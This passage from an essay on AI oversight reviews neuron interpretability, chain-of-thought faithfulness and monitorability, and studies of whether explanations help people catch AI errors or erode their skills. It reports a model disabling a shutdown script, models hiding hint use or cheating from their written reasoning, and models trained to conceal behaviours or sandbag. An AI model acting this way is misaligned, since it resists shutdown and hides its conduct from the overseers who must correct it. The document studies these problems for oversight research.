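The last of those results is probably the most convincing, because a merely plausible description wouldn't help anyone write such text. The 95% figure is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires, about 98% of the passages the judge picks out will be false alarms.

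In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, researchers at Anthropic, partly support Goodfire. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

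In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons they selected by function could change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Cammarata himself thinks some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire also benefits commercially from optimism about interpretability. OpenAI discussed buying the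 company or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because a person can know what each part does without knowing what the parts do together. Digital's engineers had this problem with XCON, whose rules were readable but formed about 19 million pairs. The poles in Qwen3-32B form more than 5 trillion pairs.

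Larger models also have more parts that matter at any moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) noted that Goodfire had measured the effect of removing weak activity in only one model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed was still about twenty times as high in the largest model, because it has far more neurons.

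The most important criticism for oversight is that a label for a neuron doesn't predict what the model will do in a new situation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether an explanation tells anyone more about a model's behaviour than reading the prompt would, and proposes harder tests, such as patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, strings of nonsense, and prompts written to get round its safety training. Goodfire's made-up passages show that its descriptions can predict how a neuron responds to new text. Nobody has yet shown that they can predict that a model will, for example, attack a real company during a security exercise. The pneumonia researchers rejected their network because they were worried about this sort of unknown.

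Goodfire's work still makes one part of the problem look easier. If single neurons are mostly readable, researchers who suspect something specific can look for the relevant neurons without first training 30 million features.

### Chain of thought as a trace

A chain of thought looks much more like MYCIN's trace than a list of active neurons does. It is in ordinary language, so anyone can read it without special tools, and it names things that a doctor or programmer can dispute. It also helps the model reach its answer. A language model takes in its own earlier words each time it produces a new one, so it can use intermediate results that it has written down. Models generally do better on long problems when they can do this.

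Reading a model's chain of thought and testing what it suggests can sometimes settle a question about the model's behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had occasionally disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when the prompt asked it not to. This looked like resistance to being shut down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. The reasoning alone gave them only a guess, so they tested it by changing the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time.

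MYCIN's trace needed no such test because it recorded the computation. If the history tree listed Rule 037, the program had applied it, and any rule missing from the tree had played no part in the answer. A language model's chain of thought, by contrast, is part of its output. The network carries out billions of multiplications to produce each fragment of that text, and these can depend on things that never appear in it.

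Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. They can test this by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible reasoning for it. Across this and a similar test, the researchers read 426 explanations for answers that the added influence had favoured, and only one mentioned it.

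Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

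A physician reading one of those chains of thought would have been worse off than one reading MYCIN's explanations. MYCIN's explanations left out why a rule was correct, but she could ask a specialist about that. The chain of thought leaves out the consideration that decided the answer and gives a respectable one instead, so nothing prompts her to ask. Clancey's physicians sometimes did the same when they justified their own rules.

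These results don't show that three-quarters of written reasoning is misleading, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out or needing to mention it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2023 that how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies greatly by task. When they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, the answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. The chain of thought is best as evidence of how a model reached an answer when the model couldn't have reached it otherwise.

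Supervisors can also manage without complete faithfulness. They mainly need *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another that was learning to write software. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions, because the cheating model often wrote down what it was about to do.

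The same experiment showed that people can easily lose this evidence. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it largely stopped doing so but kept cheating. A programmer could not have trained MYCIN's trace to look better while the program went on applying the same rules. A chain of thought is informative partly because developers choose not to reward models for reasoning that looks good.

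The chain of thought may also become less informative as models become more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported signs of this in 2026. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's finding is about what the model can do, not how often it leaves out something important in ordinary use. OpenAI's is more directly worrying because it compares how much a monitor can learn from each model's reasoning. These results are easier to believe because neither company benefits from publishing them about its own products.

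If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, supervisors will depend more on looking inside the network, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and use monitors that do this. Anthropic has developed a "lens", a calculation that turns the activity in a middle layer into words for the concepts it represents. A version described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates* reveals the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. In the Dallas example, such a tool would ideally show "Texas" even though the model never wrote it.

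## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Readable models, chains of thought and tools such as Anthropic's lens all give people some account of why a system produced its output. If oversight requires understanding, people with such an account should catch more mistakes than people who see only the output. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by giving several groups similar advice and showing only some of them the reasons for it. In most of these experiments the reasons made little difference to how many mistakes people caught, and in some they made things worse. A few recent results with language models are more encouraging.

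### Attitudes to a depression adviser

In one early trial, psychiatrists and non-psychiatrists evaluated a program from the expert-system era that advised non-psychiatrists on treating depression. The program's explanations improved the non-psychiatrists' attitudes to its recommendations. Among psychiatrists, the effect depended on the content of the particular recommendation and explanation.

The psychiatrists could compare the program's reasons with what they already knew, so a weak reason presumably lowered their opinion of the advice. The non-psychiatrists, who were the intended users, seem to have liked the advice better whenever it came with reasons, which would be a problem if the advice were wrong. But the trial measured attitudes, as did the survey in which physicians asked for programs that explain themselves, so it can't show whether either group would have rejected a mistake.

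### A readable model with a visible mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested directly whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, the researchers asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added up contributions such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. The researchers matched the two versions to give the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in participants' answers came from how much of the model they could see.

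The most important case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction far too high. Participants who were shown the formula could have found the cause of the mistake in it. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, their own estimates stayed closer to the model's bad prediction than those of people who weren't shown the formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

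People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-fact version, although they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment they added a line of text pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In the third, participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The formula seems to have done harm mainly by distracting people, but someone who has already noticed that an apartment is strange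 can use it to work out what went wrong.

### Explanations that raise agreement

Several studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with such a model more often would have improved their scores.

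Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, and people accept its answer 70% of the time whether or not it is right. They will be right in

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases

Now suppose the model adds explanations that are persuasive but contain no useful information, so people accept 80% of its answers:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases

Accuracy is eight points higher, but people catch 20% of the model's mistakes instead of 30%. Researchers who reported only accuracy would count these explanations as a success.

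To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

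| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of the recommendation | 88% |

Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and people had learned to be suspicious.

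The team also tried showing people a counter-argument whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less on those questions, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. On the reviews, replacing the program's explanations with ones written by a person made no significant difference, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

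### Clinicians and a biased model

Members of the public may not know enough to recognise a bad reason, but clinicians should have a better chance. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw image-based explanations that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

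| Help from AI | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

This case is fairly similar to the pneumonia one, in which physicians could see that a model had learned something false about asthma. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanatory images showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these images were still much less accurate than they had been without AI.

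The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have undone more than half of the harm or added slightly to it, so the trial can't show that they were useless. It also tested a rather poor kind of explanation. Unlike the asthma rule, which stated its conclusion in words, a highlighted bone only shows which part of the image influenced the model. Clinicians have to work out for themselves that the model is using weak bones as evidence for a diagnosis.

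Similar images added little in a smaller experiment with a model that hadn't been sabotaged. In that experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced those predictions. The second increase was not statistically significant.

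Explanations could help people catch many errors, because professionals can be very prone to over-reliance, which means accepting advice they should reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These results show that expertise only partly protects people from over-reliance, but they don't measure how many errors radiologists miss in practice, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

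### What many experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

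It mattered much more who was better at the task. In one set of experiments with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at identifying birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, knowing about birds helps people catch a bird classifier's mistakes more than the classifier's explanations do. The psychiatrists' more selective reactions to the depression adviser fit this view. This is a problem for people overseeing systems that are better than they are at the task, because they are least able to recognise those systems' mistakes.

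More recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, when the AI explained itself (*p* = 0.002). This seems to conflict with the earlier finding about explanations, but the gain was in accuracy, speed or quality, and the earlier calculation shows how accuracy can rise while people catch fewer mistakes. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways too. People and AI together still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

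### Language models that argue for their answers

A language model can give an argument in plain language, which people might find easier to judge than a formula or a highlighted X-ray. The best evidence that this helps comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They divided 80 people into four equal groups and gave each person ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that four of the ten answers were wrong.

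| What people saw with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the model more persuasive, people would have followed more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones. The group that read explanations was also the only one to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. These results are what the oversight argument predicts, but each group had only 20 people, and those who read explanations still missed more than half of the model's mistakes.

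The same researchers got a very different result with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. They asked 27 people for an answer, then showed them the AI's prediction, and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. People's confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities instead. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups got advice from different models.

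Whether an explanation helps people catch errors may depend on whether they can check it. A reader without specialist knowledge can check a written argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, but a description of a visual pattern is probably harder to check against the pattern. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar view from Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together because they don't help people verify the answer.

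Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't check, from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school. Each judged eight answers by a language model, half of them wrong, and each group had 25 people. The last column follows from the accuracies reported in the paper.

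| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

Reading the model's full reasoning helped people recognise right answers but not wrong ones. Only seeing arguments on both sides seems to have helped people do both, and the improvement in catching mistakes is small enough to be chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations create false trust. But their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. The experiment is better evidence that explanations fail to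 help people catch mistakes than that they make people more gullible.

Specialists can check more of an explanation than other people can. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, some without help and some with GPT-4. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis without an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped the radiologists spot errors.

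Other figures from the experiment make that doubtful. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also had better advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, these radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time, almost the same as the 30.6% for those who saw only a brief output. On cases where the advice was equally good or equally bad in every group, the step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. The reasoning did work much better than a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list accepted a wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time.

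People can also catch more mistakes when they can compare an explanation with something outside it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links to sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, and that visible inconsistencies in an explanation worked as a warning. But people have to use the links, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies inspect the evidence.

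### Explanations that don't reflect the model

A model's explanation may also misdescribe how it reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, for instance, it described carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine language models and found that they had often settled on an answer well before their written reasoning reached it. In those cases, the rest of the reasoning looks like deliberation but has little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

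Whether an explanation describes what the model actually did matters less for judging an answer than for judging the system. An argument about an LSAT question is good or bad regardless of how the model reached its conclusion, so a reader can use it to catch a mistake. But someone who wants to know whether the model will make the same mistake again needs to know how it reached its answer. Even a complete and accurate record could be hard to use. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in chains of thought complained that the chains were too long and repetitive, and struggled to follow them when the model corrected itself or changed direction.

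### Specialists who inspect a system

The third premise of the oversight argument requires only that somebody understand the system, so it may not matter much if ordinary users can't find a model's flaws, as long as trained investigators can.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, failed. This is evidence that deeper access helps specialists. But the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the network, so the result doesn't show that they needed to understand the network. Only one team had the more limited access, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

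*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later audit in which a team of three or four specialists was asked which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified one model correctly, and only two after getting more access.

Researchers have also started to use AI agents as investigators, which allows many more trials. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and to deny them when asked. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could make ten guesses about each behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it had the best extra tool, which sent the model many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the network helped with some models, but were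 less useful overall than the best tools for studying behaviour alone.

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but still didn't improve the investigation. The agent didn't use them enough, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments missed a mistake even though the formula showed them its cause. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

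Investigators may not need to look inside medical models that work from a table of facts about each patient. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) compared language models that could see a simulated clinical network's weights with ones that could only query it, and both groups found its contents equally well. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested an AI auditor on 32 models that were trained on real data and had flaws planted in them. The auditor saw only the models' predictions and found the flaws in 96% of runs. This supports Krishnan's view that people can often find a problem by testing a model without interpreting it.

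The auditor also reported many problems that the researchers found were not real. The unexpected relationships it reported were no more likely to hold in later patients than those found by a standard statistical search. Someone who knows the medicine still has to judge the findings, as with the asthma rule.

A weakness of these audits is that the investigators were looking for something researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the flaw into a model, and that it's unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviour will also find behaviour that developed naturally.

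### What a fair test would need

Most of these experiments test whether a person with a minute or two and a single answer will notice that it's wrong, which is narrower than what the oversight argument is about. The pneumonia researchers knew the medicine, were looking for faults, and could change or reject the model when they found one. A fair test would give people in that position a system with realistic flaws, including some that don't show up in ordinary accuracy scores, and measure whether they find and fix more of them when they can see the system's reasons.

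To test whether understanding a system helps people catch its errors, researchers would have to show every group the same outputs, as in the apartment experiments, so that better advice isn't mistaken for better oversight. They would also need separate evidence that the explanations accurately describe the system. They should count the mistakes people catch and the correct outputs they wrongly reject, rather than rely on overall accuracy or reported trust. A group without explanations should get the same amount of time to test the system by changing its inputs. Otherwise the experiment could show that investigating the system helps without showing that understanding it does.

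Such a test needs many cases if the system makes mistakes at a realistic rate. Suppose people catch 30% of a system's mistakes without explanations, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 40%. They need about 350 mistakes in each group. That takes 700 cases per group if the system is wrong half the time, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and about 17,500 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Researchers can use far fewer cases by planting more mistakes, but people who see a system fail every few minutes will probably watch it more carefully than a doctor whose system has been right all week.

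## Whether people's own skill and knowledge decline

People who supervise a system need knowledge of the subject as well as information about the system. The physicians who distrusted the asthma rule, for example, already knew about asthma. People who hand work to a machine may gradually lose this knowledge, and might then miss mistakes even in a fully readable system.

### How well people understand ordinary devices

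People's understanding was often shallow before AI arrived. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After trying to write step-by-step explanations of how several of the devices worked, the students rated their understanding lower.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is more specific than general overconfidence, because ratings fell much less, or not at all, when similar tests covered facts, procedures or film plots. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible mechanisms, which suggests that people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together. A printed list of if-then rules could plausibly have the same effect. Scientists may have this illusion too, according to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*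 (2009), a philosophical paper that draws on Keil's experiments.

Accountants and doctors may therefore overestimate how well they used to understand their work, or how well they understand it now. To find out whether skill has declined, researchers have to test what people can do without the machine.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known argument that automation erodes skill concerns chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observes that engineers may automate such work because they regard human operators as unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

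Taking over from a machine requires skills that people keep only by using them. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching a machine do this, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. She will also step in mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Suppose she used to deal with 500 disturbances a year and a new control system handles 98% of them. That leaves her ten a year to practise on, all of them too unusual for the system to handle.

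Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge adds that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, skills that nobody could expect later generations to have.

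Watching the machine doesn't keep operators in practice. Even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Requiring them to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Opacity makes it even harder for operators to check a computer's decisions, a problem Bainbridge describes. She argues that if operators have to check these decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise, operators who disagree with the computer can't trace back through its decisions to see how far they agree. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to say why the operators' judgement should settle the disagreement.

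Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on simulators. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies too. She thinks the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

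### Endoscopists without their AI

Bainbridge explains how skill could decline, but measuring the decline is difficult. The most discussed attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Learned models can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a model in late 2021. The centres used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

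The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

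Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who got used to the model became less focused when they worked without it. But their study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says this extra work might have left the doctors tired or short of time. He also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

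The results with the AI switched on don't show why detection fell. Endoscopists who had its help found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had managed before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. They may have become less attentive with or without help, or busier clinics and different patients may have lowered both rates. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. The two centres that started with the highest rates also fell the most, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, a more serious kind, barely changed.

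A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

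| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group's apparent improvement between the first and last phases disappears once the researchers allow for which endoscopists did the later examinations. Three of the seven had done 25 or fewer. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. A lasting loss as large as the 31% fall estimated in the Polish study therefore looks unlikely, although that estimate was for the odds of finding an adenoma rather than any polyp.

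Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

A longer study in Japan covered 53 endoscopists over three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small harmful effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later got better results, but it covered only six endoscopists. The evidence that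 experienced doctors lose skill is thin so far. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI in only one study, the Polish one.

Even a real loss might be worth accepting if AI is nearly always available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, 36% with its help, and 22% without its help once they are used to it. If they use AI in a fraction *a* of examinations, the overall rate is

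36*a* + 22(1 − *a*)

which exceeds the original 28% when *a* is above 6/14, or about 43%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect, however, that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups may already have been doing worse than usual without AI. With the 25.3% that the Polish endoscopists achieved using AI, no value of *a* would make up for the loss.

### Programmers learning something new

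Beginners who use AI may never acquire the kind of skill that endoscopists with decades of practice could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that was able to write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

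The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.010). They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which people have to do when they supervise an AI programmer. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

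The researchers watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
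| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took only slightly longer than those who had it write everything. This is encouraging, but the groups were very small. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask about concepts may learn more under any conditions.

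The researchers had trouble finding a comparison group that didn't use AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure what they would remember months later. Current coding agents do far more of the work than the trial's assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that don't require them to think of a question. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, argues in its account of the trial that people will still need coding skills to catch errors and oversee AI. The company sells coding tools, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

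In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior software developers said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, searching and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers said they had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use. They still asked them about a project's conventions, business rules and overall design. These reports agree with the quiz results, but they are weaker evidence because people are poor judges of their own understanding.

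### Accountants whose software could explain itself

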